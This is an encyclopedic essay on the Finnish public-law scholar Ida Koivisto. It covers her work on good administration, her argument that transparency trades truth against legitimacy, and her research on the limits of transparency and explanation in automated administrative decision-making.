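# Ida Koivisto: Finnish legal scholar of transparency and automated administration

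## Who is Ida Koivisto, and how did research on good administration lead to transparency?

Ida Koivisto is a Finnish legal scholar and professor of public law at the University of Helsinki who studies how public authorities win acceptance for the power they use. *The Transparency Paradox* (Oxford University Press, 2022) is Koivisto's critical study of transparency, the ideal that power should be open to view so that people can understand, judge and control it. Koivisto argues that transparency cannot deliver both the whole truth about power and public acceptance of that power.

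Since 2020 Koivisto has applied the argument to decisions made by computers. Koivisto has visited an ethics centre in Toronto and a research centre for computers and law in Norway in connection with this subject, and in April 2026 gave a lecture at Leiden Law School in the Netherlands on what Koivisto calls "new humans". European rules such as the EU's AI Act require "human oversight" or "human intervention" in automated processes. According to Leiden University's *Humans as a Legal Technology* (2026), Koivisto argued that the human in these phrases is an abstract figure with legal functions, whose relation to actual human beings is far from clear. If that is right, adding a human to an automated process does not by itself settle worries about its legitimacy, meaning whether the people subject to its power accept that power as rightful.

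### The legal ideas behind the work

Public law governs the state and its dealings with people, and administrative law is the part that governs public authorities. Nobody can avoid administrative law, although Koivisto (2014) concedes in *Johdatus hyvään hallintoon* ("Introduction to good administration"), a textbook for applicants to the Helsinki law faculty, that it makes people think of paperwork and dusty offices. Someone who never encounters criminal law will still attend school, use public health care, apply for student aid or a building permit, and pay tax. In all of these dealings, an authority may do only what the law permits. Koivisto's example is the urgent taking of a child into care, which is forbidden unless a legal provision allows it.

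Good administration is the set of standards of fair procedure and service that people may expect from public authorities. Section 21 of the Finnish constitution protects it as a basic right. People have the right to have their case handled properly and without undue delay by the competent authority, to be heard, to receive a decision with reasons, and to appeal. The Administrative Procedure Act of 2003 adds duties for officials, who must act impartially and proportionately, treat people equally, give advice and use good language.

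The publicity principle (*julkisuus* in Finnish) is the Nordic legal rule that official documents are public unless a law makes them secret. It dates from Sweden's Freedom of the Press Act of 1766, passed when Finland was still part of the Swedish realm. According to Tampere University's profile of the legal scholar Riku Neuvonen, the law had until then banned people from spreading information about how the authorities used their power. Publicity is now a basic right in Finland, and Koivisto (2021) notes in *Miksi läpinäkyvyyden ihanne globalisoituu?* ("Why is the ideal of transparency globalising?") that it shares a section of the constitution with freedom of expression. Lawyers often use "publicity" and "transparency" as synonyms, but publicity is the older term in Nordic law and has firmer legal content. Transparency has more recently become a separate legal standard, mainly through the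 EU's data protection regulation.

In automated decision-making (ADM), a computer system makes a decision without human involvement in the individual case. Finnish law has allowed fully automated administrative decisions since 2023, though authorities were already making them before then, as the University of Oslo (2024) noted when announcing a talk by Koivisto. ADM makes it harder to uphold the rights to a hearing and to reasons, which lawmakers wrote with human officials in mind. Koulu and Koivisto studied this problem in *Miten hyvä hallinto digitalisoidaan?* ("How can good administration be digitalised?").

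### Helsinki, New York, Florence

Koivisto began preparing for the law faculty's entrance examination with *Julkisoikeuden perusteet* ("Foundations of public law", 2000) by Kaarlo Tuori, a leading Finnish theorist of public law. Eleven years later Koivisto defended a doctoral thesis at the University of Helsinki in front of the same Tuori. (The applicants of 2014 had Koivisto's own textbook to read.)

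Koivisto tells this story in the 2021 article in the law journal *Lakimies*, writing that without Tuori's example it would hardly have seemed worth the trouble to try to understand thinkers such as Michel Foucault, Jürgen Habermas, Niklas Luhmann and Carl Schmitt. Koivisto also complains, half-jokingly, that Tuori had already written about every apparently new topic in the 1980s. Tuori's influence shows in Koivisto's method, which draws on social theory at least as much as on statutes and case law.

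Koivisto's dissertation, *Hyvän hallinnon muunnelmat* ("Variations of good administration", 2011), examined the concept of good administration and the different discourses around it, meaning the settings in which people use the phrase, each with its own vocabulary and assumptions. Its main finding, reflected in the title, is that no single definition covers all the variations of good administration. Koivisto then wrote about the theme in English in *Varieties of Good Governance* (2014), an article whose subtitle proposes a "discursive plurality".

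The textbook of the same year shows how widely ideas of good administration vary. In Finland, good administration started as a moral rule and became a basic right. In the EU, it is a general principle of law and an article of the Charter of Fundamental Rights (partly through Finnish influence, Koivisto notes), and codes of conduct for officials who deal with the public also cover it. The Council of Europe, the human rights organisation to which nearly all European states belong, has its own basic rules on it. People also use closely related words for quite different purposes, as when a citizen appeals because an authority gave no reasons for its decision, or when an international body promotes "good governance" abroad.

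Tuori reviewed the dissertation in the journal *Oikeus* in 2011 and objected that Koivisto had discussed the global side of good administration but left out the debate on global administrative law. She had said she needed to keep the project manageable. Global administrative law is a body of scholarship that took shape at New York University in the 2000s. Its proponents start from the premise that much regulation now comes from international organisations, networks of national regulators and private standard-setters, which act like administrative authorities but belong to no state. They ask whether the principles that bind national authorities, such as hearing those affected, giving reasons, accepting review and being transparent, should also bind these bodies.

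Tuori did not think Koivisto was justified in leaving out a group of scholars who were moving the principles of good administration to the global level. Koivisto disputed the objection at the time, and a decade later called it understandable. It does look strong, since her study was about the ways in which people talk about good administration.

The objection made Koivisto curious enough about global administrative law to go and study at New York University. This led to a new research project, "Regulating Visibility: The Ideal of Transparency in Global Administrative Law", which ran from 2015 to 2018 with support from the European University Institute (EUI) in Florence and the Academy of Finland. Koivisto describes the *Lakimies* article as a kind of late reply to Tuori. The article began as a talk at a seminar in Tuori's honour, so she may have exaggerated his influence a little, but the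 dates and the project's title fit her account.

Global administrative law soon stopped being the project's main focus. Koivisto writes that the project changed many times but kept asking why people apply the metaphor of seeing through something to certain social and legal practices, and why the ideal has become so popular outside the law as well. The link with the dissertation is fairly clear, since in both projects Koivisto took a term that everybody favours and asked what it does for those who use it. "Good administration" expresses approval through the word "good". Koivisto observes that "transparency" conveys approval just as reliably, even when nobody has defined it, so it is hard to oppose credibly. The phrase "regulating visibility" hints at Koivisto's later view that the state uses publicity legislation mainly to regulate how much of itself people get to see.

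Koivisto held a postdoctoral Max Weber fellowship in the law department of the European University Institute (EUI) in Florence, as part of the 2015/2016 cohort. The EUI lists the University of Helsinki as the institution that awarded Koivisto's PhD, though some sources mistakenly say the doctorate was from Florence. During the fellowship, Koivisto wrote a working paper, *The Anatomy of Transparency* (2016), which contains an early version of the theory in the later book.

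### Posts at Helsinki

By 2020 Koivisto was *apulaisprofessori* of public law at Helsinki. The title causes some confusion abroad because translators render it as both "assistant professor" and "associate professor". The Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence called Koivisto an assistant professor in its 2021 article *Can transparency make automated decision-making understandable?*. The University of Oslo used "associate professor" in its 2024 announcement, when Koivisto was spending the spring as a visiting researcher at the Norwegian Research Center for Computers and Law. From September 2019 to April 2024 Koivisto was also principal investigator of a project funded by the Academy of Finland, in a team that included Riikka Koulu.

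Koivisto became a full professor between that visit to Norway and November 2025, when Finnish announcements began to use the title *professori*. Koivisto gave an inaugural lecture on 3 December 2025. Its title, as listed in the University of Helsinki's *New professors' inaugural lectures on 3 December 2025* (2025), asks whether a human actor is necessary for administrative law to be acceptable. The Leiden lecture on "new humans" addressed much the same problem four months later.

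### Transparency in the EU institutions

Alongside the theoretical work, Koivisto joined the TrUE project, which studied transparency in the EU and held its opening seminar in Helsinki in 2017. The group included Päivi Leino-Sandberg, a Helsinki professor of transnational European law, and Maarten Hillebrandt, who now teaches public management at Utrecht University. The EU expects transparency to support both public participation and efficient government, but the group suspected that these two aims conflict.

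The University of Helsinki's description of the project sets out four lines of work. The researchers studied what the EU institutions take transparency to be and how it relates to the worldwide discussion of good governance, which was also the subject of Koivisto's dissertation. They analysed the institutions' legal arguments for limiting access to documents, including the claim that openness harms efficiency. They also asked how far transparency is a legal concept, given how much EU policy consists of non-binding guidelines and notices. Finally, they used action research to find out whether access to documents works in practice. They kept in contact with institutions, agencies and NGOs to change practices as well as observe them.

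In the project's publications up to 2020, Leino-Sandberg and Hillebrandt wrote on the Council of the EU, the European Central Bank and trilogues, the closed negotiations in which Parliament, Council and Commission settle the text of EU laws. Koivisto wrote on the concept of transparency and, from 2020, on automated decision-making. In November 2018, Leino-Sandberg and Koivisto gave a joint talk in Stockholm titled "Perspectives on transparency – empirical, theoretical and value based".

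The three then edited *(In)visible European Government* (Routledge, 2024), a collection of seventeen chapters. The editors and contributors question both the theory behind transparency and its everyday use, and they see promise as well as danger in it. The first part is about method. For instance, Milka Sormunen and Davide Gnes used document requests to study how EU policy on the return of migrants had become more informal, and treated the rejections as something to learn from. The second part is theoretical and includes Koivisto's chapter, "The Human Face of Legal Transparency? Performance in Action". The third part consists of case studies, including ones on access to documents at the border agency Frontex, commercial sponsors of the Council presidency, and the Digital Services Act.

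The contributors disagree about transparency. Clare Birchall writes in favour of a "radical transparency", Emmanuel Alloa defends "playacting" as a way out of what his chapter title calls the transparency trap, and Deirdre Curtin's epilogue is titled "Against transparency. For engaged publics". But they all refuse to assume that more disclosure means better government, and on that point the volume offers some support and concrete cases for Koivisto's more abstract argument.

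In reviews of the volume, Luca Knuth credited it with "a more nuanced understanding of transparency", and Rita Guerreiro Teixeira urged lawyers and scholars from outside European law not to let the title put them off. Eugène Loos approved of inviting authors from several disciplines and recommended the book to the wider public. Evelien Brouwer found it refreshing because it makes readers rethink what transparency is for. Routledge chose these extracts for its sales page, and Guerreiro Teixeira works at the same university as two of the editors, so they are weak evidence of the book's critical reception. They do show that the book reached readers in several fields, since the reviews appeared in journals of administrative, international and European law and in one on information policy.

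### The Idman prize

On 14 November 2025 Koivisto received the K. G. Idman prize for *The Transparency Paradox*. The 12,500-euro prize comes from a fund administered by Suomalainen Lakimiesyhdistys, the Finnish association of lawyers that had published Koivisto's dissertation in 2011. The association's *Uutiskirje marraskuu 2025* (2025) explains that the prize goes every third year to the best Nordic research in international public or private law, defined broadly to include European law, comparative law and law that is becoming international. The 2025 round covered work from 2022 to 2024. The prize recognised Koivisto's work as international research, whereas the examiner of the dissertation had criticised it for lacking a global dimension.

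In the acceptance speech, *Läpinäkyvyys luo hyväksyttävyyttä tai totuutta, kumpaa haluamme?* ("Transparency creates acceptance or truth, which do we want?"), Koivisto (2025) said that Finland prides itself on being a model of publicity, and that this pride has a basis in a legal tradition dating back to the eighteenth century. Yet the Parliamentary Ombudsman, who oversees the legality of what Finnish authorities do, has written in several annual reports that the authorities constantly have trouble answering requests for information. Koivisto said there must be several reasons for this and offered the theory in *The Transparency Paradox* as one explanation.

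## Why does Koivisto call transparency a paradox?

In *The Transparency Paradox*, Koivisto (2022) rejects the usual argument for transparency, which is that people who can see how those in power govern have good reason to accept that power as rightful. Koivisto argues that disclosure that wins acceptance is managed, while disclosure that shows more of the truth tends not to win acceptance. Koivisto calls this the truth-legitimacy trade-off, and it is the paradox in the book's title.

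Koivisto developed the argument over several years. *The Anatomy of Transparency* (Koivisto, 2016) began with the partly contradictory associations of the word "transparency" and their social consequences. The 2021 *Lakimies* article set out the theory for Finnish lawyers, the book presented it in nine chapters, and the prize speech of November 2025 condensed it to three pages.

In January 2021 Koivisto also discussed the theme in a Finnish constitutional law blog post about public access to the emails of Sanna Marin, then prime minister. In the title, she asks how people *esittää* transparency, using a Finnish verb that means both "present" and "perform". To take a similar but simplified case, suppose that a journalist asks a prime minister's office for the emails behind a contested decision.

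### Understanding as seeing

Calling an administration transparent is a metaphor, since nobody can literally look through one. Koivisto thinks the metaphor works because people already treat understanding as a kind of seeing. Someone who looks at a landscape through a window doesn't need a description of it. Applied to government, the metaphor suggests that people who see for themselves what happens inside will need no explanations, and can then act to change what they have seen. Many public buildings make the metaphor literal with glass walls and roofs. The journalist in the example has the same hope, and wants to read the emails because the press release is only somebody's account of the decision.

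Koivisto calls transparency a "magic concept", a phrase public management researchers use for fashionable terms that apply to almost anything and that everyone seems to agree with. This may be why so few people ask whether transparency is a fitting metaphor. Koivisto finds it odd that belief in transparency has stayed so uncritical at a time of alternative facts and fake news, as if transparency were the last fortress of the idea that people can know reality as it is.

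In the 2021 essay *The Digital Rear Window*, Koivisto argues that people look through transparency without noticing that any medium selects some things and leaves out others. Koivisto borrows a comparison from the anthropologist Mattijs van de Port. People will say that a photograph of them is unflattering, but they do not say this of their reflection because they do not think of it as an image, even though it is a flat, reversed one.

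### Why government needs images

The window metaphor assumes that there is something on the other side to see, but public authority and the use of public money, unlike a landscape, have no appearance. Koivisto writes that removing the obstacles to seeing them often reveals "well, nothing". People can see government only through documents, statistics, plans or maps that somebody has produced to represent it.

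Koivisto calls this double character icono-ambivalence, and admits that the term may sound strange but has not found a better one. Transparency is iconoclastic, or hostile to images, because it promises to lift the veil. It is also iconophilic, or fond of images, because it usually has nothing to show without images that someone has made. An organisation that publishes clear information about its work on a website counts as more transparent than one with no website, although visitors see only what the organisation has written about itself.

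In the essay, Koivisto also asks whether such images can be accurate. The answer relies on the legal scholar Richard Sherwin's distinction between copying how a thing looks and conveying an idea of it. A portrait photograph can be a good copy of a face, but "one cannot, for example, take a photograph of power". A report on how an authority uses its power can therefore only convey an idea of that power. Readers cannot compare the report with the original, so they are left to wonder how much of it serves the people who made it.

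This is right, but readers can still check a document against other documents, or against what happened to the people affected. Whether a payment left the ministry's account doesn't depend on how the ministry describes it. Koivisto herself points out in her essay, written during the COVID-19 pandemic, that a virus infects people whether or not anyone represents it well. So the maker of an image has much more freedom with a claim like "our decision-making is open" than with a count of infections or payments.

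Emails fall in between. People write them to get work done, so they are less polished than an annual report. But they still record only what people chose to put in writing, and a decision made by phone may not appear in them.

### Transparency as praise and as blame

Koivisto also draws on everyday speech, in which people praise an institution by calling it transparent but accuse a person by saying "You're so transparent! I can see right through you!" In the prize speech, Koivisto takes the accusation to mean that someone has given an unconvincing performance. People tend to think that anyone who lies about what they want should at least hide it skilfully, and a person who is exposed against their will feels ashamed.

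Koivisto concludes from this contrast that people value only planned and controlled transparency. If so, transparency is performative, meaning that it produces an appearance for an audience rather than uncovering what was already there. The argument draws on "impression management", an idea from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who described social life as a kind of theatre in which people try to control how others see them. Koivisto's working paper distinguishes two consequences of failing at this, strategic failure and embarrassment. In the example, an email that reveals the government's fallback position in a negotiation would be a strategic failure, and an email in which the prime minister mocks a colleague would be embarrassing.

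One could object that this is a play on words. A transparent liar is one whose disguise has failed, while a transparent ministry is one that publishes its documents, and the shared word does not prove that the same mechanism is behind both. Koivisto recognizes this as a danger of essentialism, the assumption that a practice must have every feature of the metaphor people use for it, but replies that little would change if people spoke of openness or honesty instead. Yet Koivisto concedes in the same passage that people rarely blame anyone for being open or honest in the way they blame someone for being transparent, which suggests that the choice of word matters quite a lot. Goffman's point supports the theory better, because institutions try to look good whatever word they use for disclosure.

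### The trade-off

Now suppose that the prime minister's office releases the emails itself. Officials choose the date, remove some passages and add an explanation of the background. The public learns something true and may think better of the government for its openness, but it sees only what the office was willing to show. If somebody leaks the whole mailbox instead, the public also sees messages that no press officer would have let through, so it learns more about how the government works and probably thinks less of it.

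Koivisto argues more generally that controlled transparency can gain more acceptance because impression management filters the truth. Uncontrolled transparency may give access to a fuller reality, but that reality probably includes material that damages the impression, so acceptance is unlikely.

Koivisto's Finnish example is a leak about the Viestikoekeskus, a secretive signals centre of the Finnish Defence Forces. In December 2017 the newspaper *Helsingin Sanomat* used documents it had obtained to report on the centre, and wrote in the headline that hardly anyone knew what the centre did. Koivisto also mentions the disclosures by Julian Assange, Edward Snowden and Chelsea Manning.

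These cases show that a leak can matter greatly, but not how it affects legitimacy. Koivisto writes that one "must assume" that acceptance does not grow when secret documents get out, but she does not measure this. The assumption is reasonable for the first weeks after a leak but less obvious over a longer period, since a leak can lead to reforms that people later accept, and a leaked mailbox might even show that the ministers behaved well.

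### Two ways to justify power

Koivisto also asks why people expect disclosure to produce legitimacy, and finds two lines of reasoning. The *Lakimies* article calls them the democratic and the administrative rationality of transparency. (The book calls the second "public law rationality".) Both assume a state in which the ruler and the ruled are unequal and the ruler wants the trust of the ruled.

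The democratic justification comes from the social contract, Thomas Hobbes and John Locke's idea that rulers hold power because the people have handed it to them. The people are the principal and the ruler is their agent. The people can take the power back, but to judge whether they should, they need to know how the ruler has used it, and transparency gives them that knowledge. Watching also deters misconduct, because rulers who know they are being watched start to behave in ways that can withstand scrutiny. Koivisto quotes the philosopher Jeremy Bentham: "The more strictly we are watched, the better we behave."

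The administrative justification is addressed to one person at a time. Most people never sign a social contract, and between elections they must live with many official decisions whether they like them or not. Someone refused a permit wants to know why they should accept the refusal. The authority explains the legal basis for its power, how it applied the law in this case and what the person can do if they disagree. In this form, transparency resembles legal argument and works more by persuading people than by exposing officials to scrutiny.

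Koivisto suggests that Finnish law on access to documents contains a counterpart to each justification. *Yleisöjulkisuus*, or public access, lets anyone see public documents and corresponds to the democratic justification. *Asianosaisjulkisuus*, or party access, gives a person involved in a case the right to information about it and corresponds to the administrative one. Party access can also cover documents that are not public. In the email example, the journalist has to rely on public access, but a company whose licence the emails discuss might be able to see messages that the journalist cannot.

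Finland's constitution gives everyone a right to public documents, so somebody must first decide which documents are public. The main statute, the Act on the Openness of Government Activities of 1999, contains 35 grounds for secrecy, and officials must often also weigh the harm a disclosure would do. Koivisto therefore describes openness legislation as largely the management of secrecy, despite its name. Some secrets are what the American legal scholar David Pozen calls "deep", meaning that the public doesn't even know they exist. Other legal forms of transparency, such as open meetings and the authorities' own announcements, also leave room for impression management.

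Only the administrative justification is available to international organisations, because no global electorate can vote them out. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) used to see itself as a trusted adviser to its member states and kept its advice confidential, while demanding that they be transparent about their finances. Critics called this hypocritical, and since 2009 the IMF has described transparency as its new norm. The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative is a standard for oil, gas and mining that 52 countries were implementing in 2021. Governments and companies commit to disclosure voluntarily, and taking part signals virtue.

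Koivisto worries that transparency is becoming a kind of "light democracy" at this level, in which people can watch how an organisation uses its power but have no effective way to respond. Organisations then use transparency to make up for a lack of democracy, although transparency's democratic value came from the power to replace rulers. This part of the theory doesn't depend on the trade-off, because readers could not dismiss the IMF's management even if everything it published were complete and unflattering.

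### Always, or only partly?

Koivisto has stated the trade-off in stronger and weaker forms. According to the description of Koivisto's book, transparency follows an "either-or logic" and can provide "either truth or legitimacy". The University of Helsinki's *Book launch* (2022) stated that the two "cannot but form a problematic trade-off". In the prize speech, however, Koivisto called acceptance and the uncovering of truth partly (*osin*) mutually exclusive. The *Lakimies* article is also cautious, using the words "probably" and "hardly".

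A single honest disclosure that raised acceptance would refute the either-or version. The "partly" version allows for such cases, but someone still has to work out when the trade-off applies and how strong it is.

The reasoning may also be circular. Koivisto warns that simply lifting the veil is not an innocent form of transparency, because it too is planned. If it were not planned, Koivisto argues, the promised acceptance would not follow, and the event would count as an involuntary exposure. This infers the planning from the acceptance. If every disclosure that people welcome counts as planned for that reason, no evidence could count against the theory. Avoiding this would require establishing who controlled a disclosure before looking at how people reacted to it.

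Disclosure under a legal duty is the hardest case to classify because it is neither a leak nor a planned release. Suppose a court orders the prime minister's office to hand over emails that the prime minister wanted to keep private. Koivisto would probably call this controlled, since the *Lakimies* article treats the state as managing its own visibility whenever it follows openness legislation. But parliament wrote that legislation, and the prime minister has lost control of their own image. A law that compels the release of embarrassing documents could reveal the truth and strengthen acceptance of the legal system, even as it damages the prime minister. So the trade-off looks much stronger for a particular office-holder than for the state as a whole.

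### Evidence on disclosure and acceptance

Political scientists have tested part of the question by experiment. In *When does transparency generate legitimacy?*, de Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues used vignette experiments, in which participants read short descriptions of representative decision-making in schools. The researchers varied the details and measured how far people accepted the procedure. They found that transparency can generate legitimacy, but they called the common belief in a straightforward positive link "naïve" and described transparency reforms as rather unpredictable.

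This is consistent with Koivisto's theory, which predicts that managed disclosure will often raise acceptance. A vignette is about as managed as disclosure can be, since the researchers choose every word that participants read. A proper test of the trade-off would separately vary how much of the truth comes out and whether the institution controls its release. For example, participants might read the same unflattering facts either in an official statement or in a leak. If acceptance fell equally in both cases, the facts themselves would be causing the drop, and loss of control would matter less than Koivisto thinks.

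*Lying increases trust in science* starts from a paradox much like Koivisto's, that trust in science requires transparency but transparency about science reduces trust. It resolves this by looking at what institutions disclose. Transparency about good news increases trust, while transparency about bad news decreases it. Trust is not quite the same as legitimacy, but if the pattern holds for legitimacy too, truth and acceptance conflict only when the truth is unwelcome, and an institution with little to hide could provide both. Koivisto could answer that every institution has some bad news and will be tempted to publish the good news first, which is impression management again. That is plausible, but it makes the size of the trade-off depend on how well the institution behaves, which an either-or logic does not allow.

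In *Government Transparency* (2022), Porumbescu, Meijer and Grimmelikhuijsen reviewed research on institutions, organisations and individual behaviour. They argue that we need to see how these levels interact to understand why transparency works in one setting and fails in another. A single mechanism probably doesn't cover every setting, from a Swedish school board to a military signals centre.

Three scholars from the fields the book draws on commented at its launch on 12 December 2022: Robert Howse, who teaches international law at New York University; Jane Reichel, professor of administrative law at Stockholm; and Deirdre Curtin of the European University Institute.

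### Other explanations for disappointing transparency

The trade-off may help explain why Finnish authorities struggle with requests for information, the problem Koivisto raised in the prize speech. If people think less of an institution after an uncontrolled disclosure, its officials have a reason to be reluctant to release information. Koivisto suspects that this will remain part of the explanation.

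Workload could also cause delays and refusals, since a request may cover thousands of messages and an official has to check each one against the grounds for secrecy. If impression management is the main cause, delays and refusals should be most common for embarrassing documents, whereas workload would make them most common for long and complicated ones, embarrassing or not. The Parliamentary Ombudsman's complaints, as Koivisto reports them, show that the problem is persistent, but not which kind of document it affects most.

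The legal scholar Mark Fenster, whose work Koivisto cites, starts from the same disappointment. In *Transparency in search of a theory*, he observes that there is never enough disclosure, and that what there is often fails to produce a truer democracy or a more contented population. He argues that transparency rests on a theory of communication that is far too simple. If he is right, disclosure could disappoint even when nobody is trying to manage an impression. The journalist might receive and publish every email, and readers might still disagree about what they mean.

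The remedies differ too. In *Transparency in a post-fact world*, Schnell discusses three responses to the criticism that transparency reduces trust in government and polarises debate: less transparency, tailored transparency and "reasoned transparency". Schnell draws on deliberative democracy, the theory that political decisions gain their authority from a public exchange of reasons. Reasoned transparency seems close to Koivisto's administrative justification, in which an authority defends its decision to the person affected. But Koivisto points out that when transparency comes to mean explanation, authorities tell people things instead of showing them. People then have to rely on the authority's account again, although the appeal of transparency was that they could see for themselves.

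## Can transparency open the black box of automated decisions?

Anyone who can read can follow the emails an authority releases. Some of the computer systems that now make decisions about people contain nothing a person could read in this way, so it is harder to show how they work and more tempting to explain them instead. Koivisto took up this problem in *Thinking inside the box* (2020), an EUI working paper.

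Transparency is one of the main principles of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and most ethics codes for artificial intelligence include it. Koivisto argues that people call for transparency because they expect it to solve the black box problem, which is uncertainty about how an algorithmic system turns its inputs into outputs. They expect that if outsiders could see into the box, they could get its faults repaired, and automated decision-making (ADM) would become legitimate.

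Suppose a city uses a statistical model to decide who receives a housing benefit. The model, trained on ten years of earlier decisions, turns an applicant's income, address and family situation into a score, and the city refuses anyone with a low score. Koivisto told FCAI in 2021 that such models can discriminate for several reasons. The code may be poor, or the model may learn to repeat earlier decisions that were unfair to some groups. A model can also put people at a disadvantage for something nobody meant to penalise, such as where they live. Koivisto's more specifically legal worry is that statistical methods rely on differences between people to which the law should be blind.

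### Why opening the box may not help

Koivisto's argument starts from transparency's promise of "unmediated visibility". But in the housing example, someone at the city has to decide what counts as the inside of the box. The city could publish the program code, the model's learned numerical weights, the old decisions it learned from, or a two-page summary. Each shows some things and leaves out others, and the city has a reputation to protect when it chooses.

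For this reason, Koivisto argues, transparency is performative here too. The applicant sees a presentation of the system, which can't give the system the legitimacy that people expected from seeing the system itself. This is icono-ambivalence again, and in the *Lakimies* article Koivisto treats "opening the black box" as the digital version of lifting a veil. Koivisto also thinks that ADM makes the problem easier to notice. People can go on believing that they would understand a ministry if they could see inside it, but this is harder to believe about a model that consists of numbers.

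Transparency also faces more ordinary obstacles. The company that built the model may claim it as a trade secret. Koivisto points out that even if the company published everything, people have a limited ability to understand complex technical information, a familiar problem with open-source software.

The theory fits algorithms less well than governments in one respect. Power can't be shown directly, but a published program can be an exact copy of the one the city runs. If the city simply refuses everyone whose income is above a certain limit, anybody with the code can recalculate any decision and see exactly how inputs become outputs. People would still need some assurance that the city really uses the published version. But the claim that transparency cannot solve the black box problem is too strong for simple systems.

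The argument is much more convincing for large neural networks, which can have hundreds of layers and billions of weights. The University of Toronto's *Transparency in the Digital Environment*, the announcement of a 2021 conference on Koivisto's theme, warned that algorithmic governance "may not have a human understandable form to represent". An exact copy of a neural network exists, but the applicant learns nothing from reading it. This is a problem of comprehension, though, and would arise even if the city had no interest in looking good. Koivisto's working paper bases its main claim on performativity, but for complex systems incomprehensibility seems at least as important.

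### The AlgoT project

Koivisto pursued these questions with a research team in the project "The Potential and Boundaries of Algorithmic Transparency" (AlgoT). Algorithmic transparency is the effort to make the inner workings of algorithmic systems visible. The Academy of Finland funded AlgoT, according to the acknowledgements in a 2020 review of Nicolas Suzor's book *Lawless*. AlgoT is almost certainly the Academy project that Koivisto led from September 2019 to April 2024, since the funder, leader and team match, and FCAI described AlgoT as at its midpoint in September 2021.

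The University of Helsinki's *AlgoT* page lists Riikka Koulu, who directs the university's Legal Tech Lab, as Koivisto's deputy. The other members were the postdoctoral researchers Beata Mäihäniemi and Jaakko Taipale and the doctoral students Marta Maroni and Jenni Hakkarainen. The legal scholar Suvi Sankari had joined by 2021. They combined critical legal analysis with qualitative empirical research. They used science and technology studies, a field that examines how social choices shape technology, as a common framework.

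The team's main hypothesis was that algorithmic transparency fails to give algorithmic decisions sufficient legitimacy, and fails as a normative counterbalance to them. Three narrower hypotheses followed, each with its own part of the project:

- Algorithmic transparency is performative and gives no access to unmediated truth. Legal and other experts run the performance, and they may be protective of their expertise.
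- Nobody has yet defined what algorithmic governance needs in order to function.
- Law that puts the human being at its centre will inevitably face a crisis as technology develops.

At the midpoint, Koivisto reported that people increasingly recognised that transparency doesn't guarantee legitimacy, because it doesn't necessarily lead anyone to understand a system or take action. This only partly supports the main hypothesis, because it describes the debate among lawyers, ethicists and designers and doesn't show whether applicants accept a decision more readily when they know how the system works. Testing that would require experiments like those de Fine Licht and colleagues ran on decisions in schools.

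Koulu's work bears mostly on the second of the narrower hypotheses. The GDPR obliges organisations to build transparency into their systems "by design". *Crafting Digital Transparency* (2021) argues that this gives no meaningful control, because it directs attention to the finished product and away from the people who made choices and compromises while building it. Koulu's example is a Finnish web service for unemployed jobseekers. The employment authority had optimised and tested it only for laptops, but most jobseekers used phones, which couldn't open some important content. They failed to fill in required information, and the authority then demanded money back from them. Finland's Chancellor of Justice, who oversees the legality of official actions, held that good administration required the authority to consider how people would use the service.

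An applicant who read the code of that service would probably not have spotted the problem. Koulu therefore proposes opening the design process and adding access as a second aim, which designers can measure by testing whether people can use a system. This begins to define the conditions that, according to the hypothesis, are undefined. Team members also wrote about publishing source code, in Hakkarainen, Koulu and Markkanen's *Transparent Algorithms?* (2020), and about access to justice, in Kontiainen, Koulu and Sankari's *Research agenda for algorithmic fairness studies* (2022). The second paper was still an agenda three years after the project began, which suggests that much remained to be defined.

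The prediction that human-centred law will "inevitably" face a crisis is harder to assess. A project of under five years could not confirm that a crisis is inevitable, and Koivisto was still asking in the 2025 and 2026 lectures what role the human plays in administrative law.

### "Let me explain instead"

The AlgoT researchers noticed that new terms such as explainability, interpretability and intelligibility had entered the debate. Koivisto took their spread as a sign that people no longer trusted transparency to produce understanding. But replacing transparency with explanation would reverse the promise that people can see for themselves instead of believing what others say. Explanation, as Koivisto put it to FCAI, amounts to "do not believe what you see, let me explain instead", which places secondhand knowledge above firsthand knowledge.

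The technology lends some support to this worry. Developers often explain a black box by building a second, simpler model that imitates it. In the housing example, the second model might indicate that an applicant's irregular income was decisive. *Reclaiming transparency* (Busuioc, Curtin and Almada, 2022) cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's objection that such an explanation cannot be completely faithful to the original model. If it were, it would be the same as the original, and nobody would need the original. Different techniques can also single out different factors in the same decision, which lets whoever supplies the explanation choose a convenient one. Computer scientists have shown that owners can manipulate explanation models to hide bias from outside auditors, which is a literal form of impression management.

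The choice of vocabulary also matters politically. Aula and Erkkilä (2024) describe a power struggle over what algorithmic transparency means, in which each framing of the problem favours some groups over others. For example, a software company would presumably rather provide explanations than source code.

Still, an applicant can do very little with a model's billion weights, whereas learning that the city counted last year's income twice gives them something to correct and a ground for appeal. Good administration also required authorities to give reasons long before they had computers, so explanation isn't simply a debased form of transparency. Koivisto's objection is stronger against explanations that replace disclosure than against those that accompany it. EU data protection law now seems to be moving towards a firmer right to an explanation. Smith (2025), in *If transparency is the solution,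 are we really addressing the problems*, notes that recent case law has affirmed the right after a long academic debate, although Loredan (2026), in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design*, still calls it controversial.

### The rear window

Koivisto began *The Digital Rear Window* in Toronto in the spring of 2020, during the first COVID-19 lockdown. Koivisto was living in a high-rise apartment with one glass wall, watching the street through it and following the rest of the world on screens. The essay appeared the next year in a special issue of the journal *Critical Analysis of Law*. Koivisto edited the issue, which also included Koulu's article. Other contributors wrote about online tracking, corporate "transparency-washing" and the secrecy around the health of American presidents.

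In the essay, Koivisto argues that digital transparency places two layers of mediation between people and reality. Koivisto had already argued that transparency is itself a medium, and algorithms add another. When a city publishes figures on refused housing benefits, for example, officials have already chosen what to count. A search engine or social media feed then determines who sees the figures and what appears beside them. Newspaper editors used to make such selections too, but an algorithm is harder to detect. Koivisto contrasts this with television, where viewers notice the medium when an actor turns and speaks to them. With algorithms, "we do not always even know that we do not know", because users of a feed rarely have such a moment.

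The selection also differs from person to person. Koivisto draws here on Shoshana Zuboff's account of "surveillance capitalism", an economic order in which companies collect data on people's behaviour and sell predictions based on it. The companies also use what they learn to decide what to show each user. Koivisto says people online are in a hall of mirrors rather than at a window, because so much of what they see reflects their own earlier behaviour. They can choose how they appear to their friends, but not what their searches and purchases reveal to the companies.

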